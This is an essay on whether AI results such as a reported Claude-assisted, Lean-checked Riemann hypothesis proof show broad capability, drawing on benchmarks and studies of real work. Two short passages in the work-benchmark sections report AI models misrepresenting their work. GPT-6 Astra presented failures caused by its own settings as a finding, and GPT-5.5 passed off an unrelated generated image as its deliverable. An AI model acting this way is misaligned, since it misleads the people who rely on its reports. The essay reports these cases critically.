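The most important result in the October release was a weaker form of the hypothesis that Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. Riemann studied the zeta function, which begins as the sum

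ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to all complex numbers except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and Li(x) the standard estimate of it. If no zero has a real part above θ, then for some constant C

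|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C x^θ log x

Under the Riemann hypothesis, θ is 1/2, the lowest possible value. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI's model proved, is only the claim that some θ below 1 works. When x is 10²⁰, there are about 2 × 10¹⁸ primes below x. A θ of 1/2 makes x^θ equal to 10¹⁰, a tiny fraction of that total, while a θ of 0.9 makes it 10¹⁸, nearly half.

On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis, along with a generalised version that covers a wider family of functions. Zvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces much of his note. Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov about an easier problem that resembles Riemann's. Stepanov's method counts the solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that equals zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree D has at most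 D zeros, counting repeated ones separately. If it has a zero repeated M times at every solution, then

number of solutions ≤ D/M

so a large M gives a tight bound. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge wrote that he had combined two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and found the right situation to apply them. A chain of transformations called theta lifts replaced repeated zeros. Claude proposed that, for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should have √X links, or 1,000 links when X is a million. Alpöge named this as one of tens of contributions that amazed him. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make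 zero sense".

### How Lean checked the proof

Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. Lean treats a theorem as a precise description of a kind of object, and a proof as a recipe for constructing an object of that kind. To prove that the sum of two even numbers 2m and 2n is even, you must produce a number whose double is their sum. You supply m + n and cite the rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). A small program called the kernel checks that the rule exists and that you applied it correctly. It checks every step of a longer proof the same way, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

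The kernel could have a bug, so programmers have written versions in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes three other ways a proof can go wrong. The author can add an axiom that assumes what needed proving. The author can leave a gap, which Lean marks with the word "sorry", or use shortcuts that rely on software besides the kernel. The theorem in the file may also differ from the famous one. If a file defined "zeta" as a function with no zeros, Lean would accept a proof that all its zeros lie on a certain line, but the result would be worthless.

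The wording of the theorem was settled before the proof existed. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe writing a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib statement.

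The day after the announcement, the two organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. The organisations worked from an export of the proof that couldn't execute any malicious code hidden in the original files.

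Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files himself. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that he found only Lean's three standard axioms, and that one of the independent checkers accepted the proof in just over three minutes.

Most of the 17 million lines were unnecessary. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge admitted that the code was "full of garbage" and that his claim to have a 250,000-page written version was a joke. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked this shorter version. He is also writing an explanation for human readers with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. A draft from late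 November was 265 pages long and incomplete.

### Known ideas in new combinations

The Riemann hypothesis is clearly a hard problem, but a sceptic can still say that the AI only combined what people already knew. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times that OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis used many things "that people had toyed with", though he said those people might have lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. His first impression was that the proof of the full hypothesis used "completely different ingredients".

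Suppose a proof needs ten techniques in the right order, and a field has 1,000 techniques to choose from. There are 10³⁰ possible sequences, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 30 trillion years to try them all. A system that finds the right sequence in a few weeks must have a good way of telling which combinations are promising, and that is much of a mathematician's skill. Even if a proof only recombines known ideas, that is a poor reason to think a system without mathematical ability could have found it.

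The objection is stronger when it concerns concepts. In June 2025 RAND suggested that an AI would conclusively demonstrate understanding by producing a new idea that people could grasp once someone explained it, and then build on, as they did with Darwin's natural selection. *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* calls everything reinforcement learning has achieved in mathematics "conceptually stale". A model could prove many theorems with existing concepts and still be unable to invent a concept like negative numbers, which make it possible to subtract three from two.

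Mathematicians don't yet know whether the Riemann proof contains such a concept. James Maynard of Oxford said it was too early to tell how much of it was deep new theory and how much used existing techniques. Either answer would be awkward for someone who thought AI couldn't solve problems of this kind. According to Understanding AI, Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure a proof needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unrelated areas. If the proof contains something like that, AI helped to create it. If it doesn't, existing ideas can be used to prove much more than experts believed, and the inability to invent new ones limits a system less than they thought.

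### How much people steered

Alpöge's part in the proof makes it harder to say what Claude could have done alone. In a newspaper report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude had tackled the hypothesis unsuccessfully in August under someone else's guidance, which is some evidence that Alpöge's guidance mattered. But by November Claude had new results to build on, including OpenAI's, and Alpöge was using an internal version of the model, so we can't tell how much of the difference he made.

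Alpöge can't have supplied everything, though. The people who questioned Clever Hans gave the horse answers they already knew, but Alpöge didn't know how long the chain of theta lifts should be, and he couldn't fully follow the parts of the argument that Claude developed. An expert can recognise a promising direction without understanding every step, but he can't hint at a step he doesn't know.

Steering explains much less of the other results. The published prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture told the model to persist, which takes no knowledge of graph theory. Fable found the Jacobian counterexample on its own. Most of the 4,000 problems in the October release got one prompt each. People still chose the problems, and choosing a problem that is both important and solvable takes skill. But mathematicians had been choosing these problems for decades without solving them.

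One participant in the 2025 LessWrong discussion had warned against giving people all the credit for joint work. The example was a paper for which language models had suggested a conjecture and found a clearer proof, while the human authors discarded many bad attempts. The participant argued that if we credit people with every insight until a model can do the whole job alone, gradual improvement will look like a sudden leap. Wyeth replied that the authors had proved the results before the models did. That was a good objection to that example, but it doesn't apply to problems that nobody had solved.

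### Selective reporting

Companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom mention the rest. Tao discussed this selection bias in a March 2026 interview with Patel, *Terence Tao*. Willison's question about the August results shows why it matters. If OpenAI tried ten problems and solved all ten, each solution cost under $2,000. If it tried 100, spent up to $2,000 on each and solved ten, the success rate was 10 per cent and each solution cost up to $20,000, including the failed attempts.

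Selective reporting therefore makes a system look more reliable and cheaper than it is. It is a much weaker reason to discount a particular proof, because guessing doesn't produce a long proof that Lean accepts, however many other problems someone tries.

We know the number of attempts for the October release, and the model succeeded on 9.3 per cent of them. That isn't reliable success on open problems in general, and the rate of full solutions is lower because the 372 successes include partial progress. The average also doesn't show whether the model would solve the same problems again or was lucky with each one. But specialists had left these problems unsolved, and no human mathematician has solved or advanced 372 open problems across so many areas. The demand for insights at a human scientist's rate looked very hard to meet in February 2025. By October 2026 one model had met it for solving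 stated problems, though people still had to supply the problems and check the answers in papers without Lean code.

A company could also pick famous problems that suit AI. Zvi considers this a fair suspicion about the earlier results but not about the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named as a test more often than any other problem. Forecasters hadn't expected a proof soon, either. A week before the announcement, Metaculus forecasts pointed to 2035. Thirty-five days before the announcement, Tao had said that a proof needed something beyond current AI and might come in 2050. When asked, Claude put the probability of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 per cent.

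### Solving problems as a means to an end

Tao's own objection to AI mathematics applies even when the problems are hard. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, he argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that "blind optimization" of it now harms mathematics. People usually learned something from a solution because finding it required understanding the problem. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that until recently, convincing others that a theorem was true and explaining why were the same act. Lean makes it possible to do the first without the second. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the Riemann proof, said that mathematicians knew it was correct but didn't know what it was.

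Other mathematicians share some of this unease. Maynard was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. In *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, Bumiller reports Tao's fears that young mathematicians may lose years of work and that companies are using mathematics mainly to test their models.

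These are mostly objections to what companies do with AI, and someone can accept all of them and still think the models are very capable. In fact, Tao's worry about young mathematicians makes sense only if the models can solve the problems those people were working on.

Part of the objection does concern ability. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* describes mathematical judgment as the skill of telling a result that is "correct, but boring" from one that could change how people think about a whole area. Solving problems that people have already chosen is little evidence of that skill. Researchers have also been frustrated by how badly AI explains its arguments, and the 199-page paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis didn't relieve that frustration. So the evidence that AI can find proofs is much stronger than the evidence that it can explain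 them or decide which questions are worth asking. Researchers can test its ability to explain by examining Claude's help in shortening the Riemann proof and in Rubinstein's attempt to explain it.

### Whether the standard moved

Several people said what would impress them before it happened:

| Who, and when | What they asked for or expected | What had happened by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
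| Wyeth, February 2025 | A proof of an open conjecture that nobody had constructed for the purpose | AI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May and proved the cycle double cover conjecture in July |
| A reply to Wyeth, February 2025 | Insights that a model produces and recognises on its own, as often as human scientists do | One model solved or advanced 372 of about 4,000 problems that people gave it |
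| RAND, June 2025 | A new concept that people can understand and build on | Mathematicians were still studying the Riemann proof |
| Tao, March 2026 | A new type of mathematics, or a new connection, as the likely price of proving the Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude proved it, and nobody yet knew whether it contained either |

Critics often seem to raise the standard after every success, partly because different people's standards are treated as one person's. RAND wanted a new concept in 2025, before AI had solved any of the famous problems, and is entitled to keep asking for one. Tao also gave his warning in advance. On 3 September, days before OpenAI's announcement, he described how a company could solve the Navier–Stokes problem while adding almost nothing to mathematics, according to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026).

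Wyeth didn't quietly replace his test either. Months after his challenge, in a discussion of *LLM Daydreaming*, he still found the examples people had offered weak and was surprised nobody had found better ones. After Aaronson described GPT-5's help, Wyeth wrote that anything slightly more convincing would change his mind. In 2026 he said he now expected much faster progress.

Anyone who used to say that AI couldn't prove a theorem people cared about, and now says such theorems don't matter, has changed their standard. They may have good reasons for valuing new concepts more highly, but they should admit their earlier prediction was wrong. They could also say now what would count as a new concept in the Riemann proof, before Rubinstein and others finish explaining how it works.

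## Whether strength in one field shows general capability

The Riemann proof shows that Claude can do very hard mathematics with an expert's guidance, but people disagree about what else it shows. Understanding AI quotes the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said people had named the hypothesis in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The same article considers the possibility that the skill behind the proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, in which case models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

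### Three senses of general capability

Part of the disagreement is about what "general" means. It may mean that a system can do everything a person can, or, more weakly, that it does most things well. It may also mean that the system's abilities have a common cause, so that whatever makes it better at one kind of task tends to make it better at others.

If an AI system keeps failing under good conditions at even one task that people can do, it is not universally capable. But no individual person is either; few number theorists, for example, can also rewire a house.

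One failure hardly affects the claim that a system is broadly capable. If a system can do 90 per cent of tasks, a random sample of ten will include at least one failure about 65 per cent of the time. The failures that people share online aren't a random sample, because someone picked them for being funny. To refute the claim, a critic needs many failures on tasks that were not chosen to show the system failing.

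A system can fail badly at one task even if its abilities share a common cause. Fitness helps people both run and swim, but a very fit runner who has never had a swimming lesson may still sink. How much we can infer about a system's ability to run errands from its ability to prove theorems depends on whether abilities rise and fall together. If mathematical ability had nothing in common with other abilities, the Riemann proof would be evidence about mathematics only.

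### Evidence that abilities rise together

If there is a common cause, models that do well on one test should usually do well on others. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which estimates how much of the variation in many scores could come from a few hidden quantities. Suppose models take k tests and every pair of tests has the same correlation r. A single factor can then account for this share of the variance:

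(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With four tests, the share is 85 per cent when the correlation is 0.8 and 25 per cent, or one test's share, when there is no correlation.

Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed leaderboard results for more than 1,200 models and reported a single factor that accounted for 85 per cent of the variance. In the same year, Burnell and colleagues compared 29 models on 27 tasks and needed three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

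Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that results like these depend on which models are compared and can change within months as new ones appear. A leaderboard that includes both tiny and very large models will produce high correlations, because a large model trained on more text is better at almost everything. Differences among the best models may follow another pattern, just as height predicts weight much better in a group of toddlers and adults than among professional basketball players.

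The tests also leave out some abilities. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 benchmarks and found that most required no spatial reasoning or understanding of other people's minds. A factor common to all the tests may therefore not extend to planning a wedding, which involves a good deal of both.

Evidence from progress over time partly avoids the first problem. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI performed on over 6,000 workplace tasks. They tested whether AI improves in sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks or gradually across many tasks at once. They found little sign of sudden jumps and concluded that progress is mostly broad and continuous. But they included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so their result doesn't cover most physical work.

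Robotics is a harder test of whether ability spreads, because controlling an arm seems to have little to do with text. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models now rank first and second in the company's index of robot-control systems, ahead of every system with an architecture designed for robots. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 became much better at controlling robots even on tasks it had never been explicitly trained to do. These are its scores and those of two other models on a coding test and a test with a simulated two-armed robot, in per cent:

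| Model | Coding (FrontierSWE v2) | Robot control (RoboDojo) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.3 | 27.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5 | 29.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9 | 64.9 |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, as expected if a shared ability affects both scores. But GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by nine points at coding and by only two at robot control, while Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra by four points at coding and by 35 at robot control. Something other than a shared ability must explain most of the 35-point gap. It could be better vision, or training on related material that Anthropic hasn't described.

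Zhou and colleagues compared 15 models and found more direct evidence that different abilities have separate causes. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Training models to reason at length before answering helped more with logic, arithmetic and, to the researchers' surprise, understanding people's minds. Developers can therefore improve some abilities much more than others, even though many tend to improve together.

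### The jagged frontier

Unevenness became a standard theme after a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as proposing ideas for a new shoe, consultants who used it completed 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced much better work than those who didn't. The researchers also designed a business problem that looked similar but required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes, and consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it correctly. The boundary of what GPT-4 could do was jagged because tasks that seemed equally hard fell on different sides of it, and the consultants often couldn't tell which side a task was on.

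That boundary has since moved a long way, but newer models are uneven too. RTTNews' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Astra With Major Advances In AI And Coding* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional computer work.

A percentage score depends on the questions as well as on the model. If Agents' Last Exam had more easy assignments, the same model would score higher. A higher score in mathematics than in office work therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is better at mathematics.

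Comparing two models on the same tests avoids this problem. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 69 per cent on a set of business workflows, up from 60 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But on GDPval-AA v2, a test based on tasks from 44 occupations, it scored about 45 Elo points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, which means that judges would prefer the older model's work about 56 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra took only 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for the older model, so it may have stopped too early rather than lacked the skill to do better.

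### Rating what a question demands

Zhou and colleagues' method, published in Nature in 2026, separates how hard the questions are from how good the model is. They wrote 18 scales, each for one thing that a question might demand. Eleven cover abilities, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and picking out relevant information, and five cover kinds of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, or how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to finish. Every scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or more, with three example questions for each level.

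GPT-4o then rated 16,108 benchmark questions on all the scales. Five people rated a sample, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with theirs, with an average correlation of 0.86. One question tests whether the solver knows that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, even though Anne has since moved it. It might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for arithmetic.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers keep only the questions that demand no more on any other scale. They plot the share the model answers correctly at each level, then fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. It should therefore answer about half the questions at that level correctly, more at lower levels and fewer at higher ones.

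Llama answered 62 per cent of these science questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions to the test would lower its average to below 40 per cent, but would not change its success rate at each difficulty level or its ability score of 4.3.

Doing this for every scale gives a profile, which can explain particular failures. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question requires level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2. Its strength on the third scale doesn't help. Zhou and colleagues also trained a program to predict from the ratings which questions a model would get right. On unfamiliar benchmarks, it was more accurate than programs that used the text of the questions.

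The method covers only written questions, GPT-4o's ratings could contain mistakes that human raters share, and the models in the study are now old. The ratings also don't cover tasks that take hours and use many tools.

### What failing an easy question shows

The curve makes it possible to work out how much different failures should count. Take one model with an ability of 4.3 and another with an ability of 2, and suppose that both follow the curve

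P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5(ability − demand)))

The 1.5 sets the steepness and is made up for this example. The table gives the probability of each result, and the last column gives the likelihood ratio.

| Question and result | Ability 4.3 | Ability 2 | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, wrong | 0.7% | 18.2% | The weaker model, 26 to 1 |
| Level 1, right | 99.3% | 81.8% | The stronger model, 1.2 to 1 |
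| Level 5, wrong | 74.1% | 98.9% | The weaker model, 1.3 to 1 |
| Level 5, right | 25.9% | 1.1% | The stronger model, 24 to 1 |

Failing an easy question is strong evidence that a model is weak, because strong models almost never do, whereas failing a hard question is little evidence, because strong and weak models both usually fail it. It is therefore sensible for people to be alarmed by a model's silly mistakes, as they would be if a colleague couldn't add 7 and 5.

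Suppose a system answers the level 5 question correctly and gets the level 1 question wrong. The two results almost cancel out as evidence, but the combination has only about a 0.2 per cent chance under either model. When every available explanation makes the evidence this improbable, something is probably wrong with the explanations. Here the likely mistake is assuming that both questions test the same ability, or that the level 1 question is easy for this system.

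People judge a question's difficulty by how hard they find it themselves. They have spent their lives moving through rooms and running errands, so they hardly notice how much they know about both. A question can also be harder for reasons unrelated to the skill it is meant to test. Ten simple additions require no more skill at arithmetic than one, but a model that gets each right 98 per cent of the time will get all ten right only 82 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues use the volume scale to account for such cases.

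A question that spread online in early 2026 asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away. Several chatbots recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The question requires very little knowledge, but the solver has to notice an unstated fact that matters more than the distance. It also closely resembles an ordinary question about short trips, to which "walk" is usually a good answer. People picture the errand and see the problem at once, so they find it hard to imagine getting it wrong.

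The answer counts against universality and against relying on those chatbots for unsupervised errands. It is weak evidence about their mathematics, which makes quite different demands. The original question is also a poor test of newer models, because so many people have explained the catch online. A tester could instead ask whether to cycle or drive to a nearby garage for an oil change. The tester should also ask about going there to pay a bill, since a model that had only learned to answer "drive" would get that wrong.

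We can learn more from a correct answer to an easy question by looking at how the model reached it. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs and other institutes took questions that the best earlier models had all answered correctly. They had an AI judge compare pairs of correct solutions, and used its verdicts to predict how newer models would do on harder questions in the same field. The predictions had less than a fifth of the error that came from assuming each new model was as good as the average earlier one. In tests on older data, however, the method underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. A relationship between performance on easy and hard questions can stop holding when developers change how they train models.

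### Results on paid work

The best evidence about breadth comes from large collections of varied tasks. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. An AI agent succeeds on a project only if human judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's.

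When the index came out in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the following results for newer models:

| Model | Projects done at least as well as the professional |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |

The agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a separate critic that reviewed their work, so the failures probably weren't due to a lack of effort by the testers. Some of the progress since 2025 is due to this improved set-up rather than better models. Fable 5 fell short on 202 of the 240 projects, which refutes the claim that it did most freelance work to a professional standard, though newer models may do better.

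Some of the failures were easy to miss. When GPT-5.5 was asked for a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, it made a crude model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of something else. An automated judge couldn't operate the 3D software well enough to notice such failures, and it gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the success rate that human judges did.

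The index also shows that human effort poorly predicts what is hard for AI. The agents did about as well on projects that had taken professionals a long time as on short ones. They could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

Results on OpenAI's GDPval are more favourable. The benchmark gives AI models tasks from 44 occupations, such as designing a sales brochure for an estate agent, and experts compare the output with work by people in those jobs. In the first results, from September 2025, the experts rated GPT-5-high, a version of GPT-5 that reasoned for longer, as good as or better than the humans just over 40 per cent of the time. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Releases List of Work Tasks It Says ChatGPT Can Already Replace*, contrasts this with 13.7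 per cent for the older GPT-4o.

The newest public scores can't be compared with those percentages because they rate models only against each other. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1866, and Claude Fable 5.2 is sixth with 1830. About 82 per cent of the time, judges would prefer Opus 5.5's work to that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose rating is fixed at 1600. But a high rating doesn't mean that a client would accept the work.

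GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ partly because GDPval tasks come with clear instructions and all the necessary files. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that even the Remote Labor Index consists of fairly self-contained projects. They expect progress on both tests to go along with real usefulness, but say that high scores wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job.

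In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested AI models on the kind of work they do themselves. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee, but every piece of work would still have needed revision or been rejected. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't produce an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work that called for judgment.

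In November, Hong and colleagues tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capabilities, and none met the standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The researchers had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time. This omission makes the results look somewhat worse than a full list of the work would.

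### Errands and guesses

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, had an AI agent copy an article from Google Docs to two websites. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that the agent moved some of the text but made a mess of the footnotes. Ho gave AI a 10 per cent chance of being able to do the whole job by the end of the year, even very slowly, and the Riemann hypothesis was resolved that November.

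OpenAI has since tried to measure performance on everyday tasks more systematically. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, about 100 ChatGPT users wrote tasks they wanted help with and the criteria for a good result. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 49.3 per cent overall, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 80 per cent. Astra scored 98 per cent on managing volunteers before a flood and 93.1 per cent on finding a kindergarten after a move.

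OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, and a plan that meets most of the criteria can still fail if it books the wrong day. The improvement still makes it hard to argue that progress is limited to mathematics and coding. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, now beats GPT-6 Astra on the test.

Being able to solve hard problems also doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise what it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test measures both how well a model recalls facts and how often it makes them up. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, two models might each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, the first might always guess, while the second might guess only twice and otherwise admit that it doesn't know.

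If all the guesses are wrong, the first model gives 40 wrong answers and the second gives two, although both answer the same number of questions correctly. Someone planning a wedding may care more about that difference than about FrontierMath scores, because an invented phone number for a caterer causes more trouble than a reply that the number couldn't be found.

Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. Unlike a mathematical problem, which states exactly what counts as a solution, a request for help with a wedding leaves the model to infer most of what the user wants. This is one user's assessment, but mostly negative feedback from others supports it, and it fits Epoch's finding that models do worse at open-ended work.

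### Whether AI has reached human-level intelligence

In February 2026 Nature published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego. They answered yes, arguing that general intelligence requires neither perfection nor mastery of every field, because no person has either. They said it also doesn't require a body or a human way of thinking. We attribute general intelligence to other people because of what they can do across many fields, and the commentary argues that we now have the same kind of evidence for language models.

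This is an argument for breadth, so the car wash example doesn't refute it. Intelligent people also make mistakes that look absurd to anyone who doesn't share their blind spots.

A better criticism is about how much unevenness "general" allows. In a comment below Hong and colleagues' article, a reader says that GPT-5 scored 57 per cent on a test of ten cognitive abilities, but only about 24 per cent under a method that penalises uneven results. One such method uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A system that scores 90 in nine fields and 1 in the tenth has an ordinary average of 81 and a geometric mean of 57. The geometric mean makes sense if the abilities have to work together, as they do in most jobs, but the ordinary average is fairer if they can be used separately. Someone who needs only a proof, for example, can ignore the field in which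 the system scored 1.

Critics can also ask what standard the work has to meet. The business professor Ethan Mollick defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. His definition excludes physical work and most whole jobs. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he concludes that Claude Fable 5.2 almost meets this limited definition, and calls it "Jagged AGI".

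Mollick asked the model to start a business, and it produced a plan that would have impressed him from a team of MBA students. He also asked for an original study in his own field. The model chose a good question about the cost of registering a company, found the data, and wrote a paper that he considered close to a real contribution. The paper was 182 pages long, because the model had added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. The model's first version of a literature course was accurate but joyless. It fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but hadn't found any of them itself.

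Mollick's examples support the commentary on the range of things a model can attempt, but they support its critics on how often the result is ready to use. Similarly, Hong found that models that met about two-thirds of the criteria for an employee's work still produced nothing Epoch could use unchanged. Whether that amounts to human-level intelligence depends on whether one compares the models with the people Epoch employs or with an average person, who couldn't do most of Epoch's work either.

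None of this settles whether success in mathematics carries over to everyday planning. Models improved at both during 2026, but developers were training them for both, so the mathematics training may not have contributed to the improvement in planning. A developer could test this by taking two copies of the same model, training one further on mathematics alone, and giving both the same everyday tasks, such as planning a wedding. If the copy with more mathematics training did better, success in mathematics would be some evidence of planning ability. Until someone publishes such a comparison, a model's record on everyday tasks is better evidence of whether it can do them than the theorems it has proved.

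## What makes a demonstration convincing

We can infer what a model can do from its results on any task only if we can rule out other explanations for those results. A success has six common alternative explanations, and a tester can guard against each.

| Condition | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Someone states beforehand what will count as success | People chose the standard to fit the result |
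| The answer is absent from the training data | The model had memorised it |
| Someone checks the answer without relying on the user's approval | The answer only pleased the user |
| The tester reports every attempt | The tester showed only the best one |
| The tester records all human help | A person supplied the insight |
| The model succeeds repeatedly | It was lucky |

Few demonstrations meet all six conditions. Mathematicians made some of the most careful attempts after a 2025 dispute about a competition for school students.

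### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives contestants six problems over two days. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of them and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Willison quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model had followed the same rules as the students, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. OpenAI had former medallists grade the proofs. Dawn (2025) reports that Google quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as confirming its model's score.

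The problems were new, so few people worried about memorisation. They disputed how the companies had produced their answers. Dolinar said the IMO couldn't validate the methods, including how much computing the companies had used, whether people had helped, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. *IMO 2025* (2025), a post by someone who helped set and grade the problems, calls claims of "official" grading misrepresentations at best, because consulting a few graders is very different from going through the official process. It argues that someone outside the companies should set and publish the rules.

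A model's result depends partly on how many attempts it gets, as the mathematician Emily Riehl explains in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Developers often have a model write several solutions and pick the strongest, which she compares to letting several students work separately and hand in only the best answer. A student with an even chance on each of the Olympiad's six problems would solve three on average. Four such students who could always recognise a correct solution would together average 5.6.

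None of this was evidence that the companies had cheated, and an unverified claim can still be true. A year later, Huawei and Xiaohongshu said their models had earned full marks on the 2026 problems, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026).

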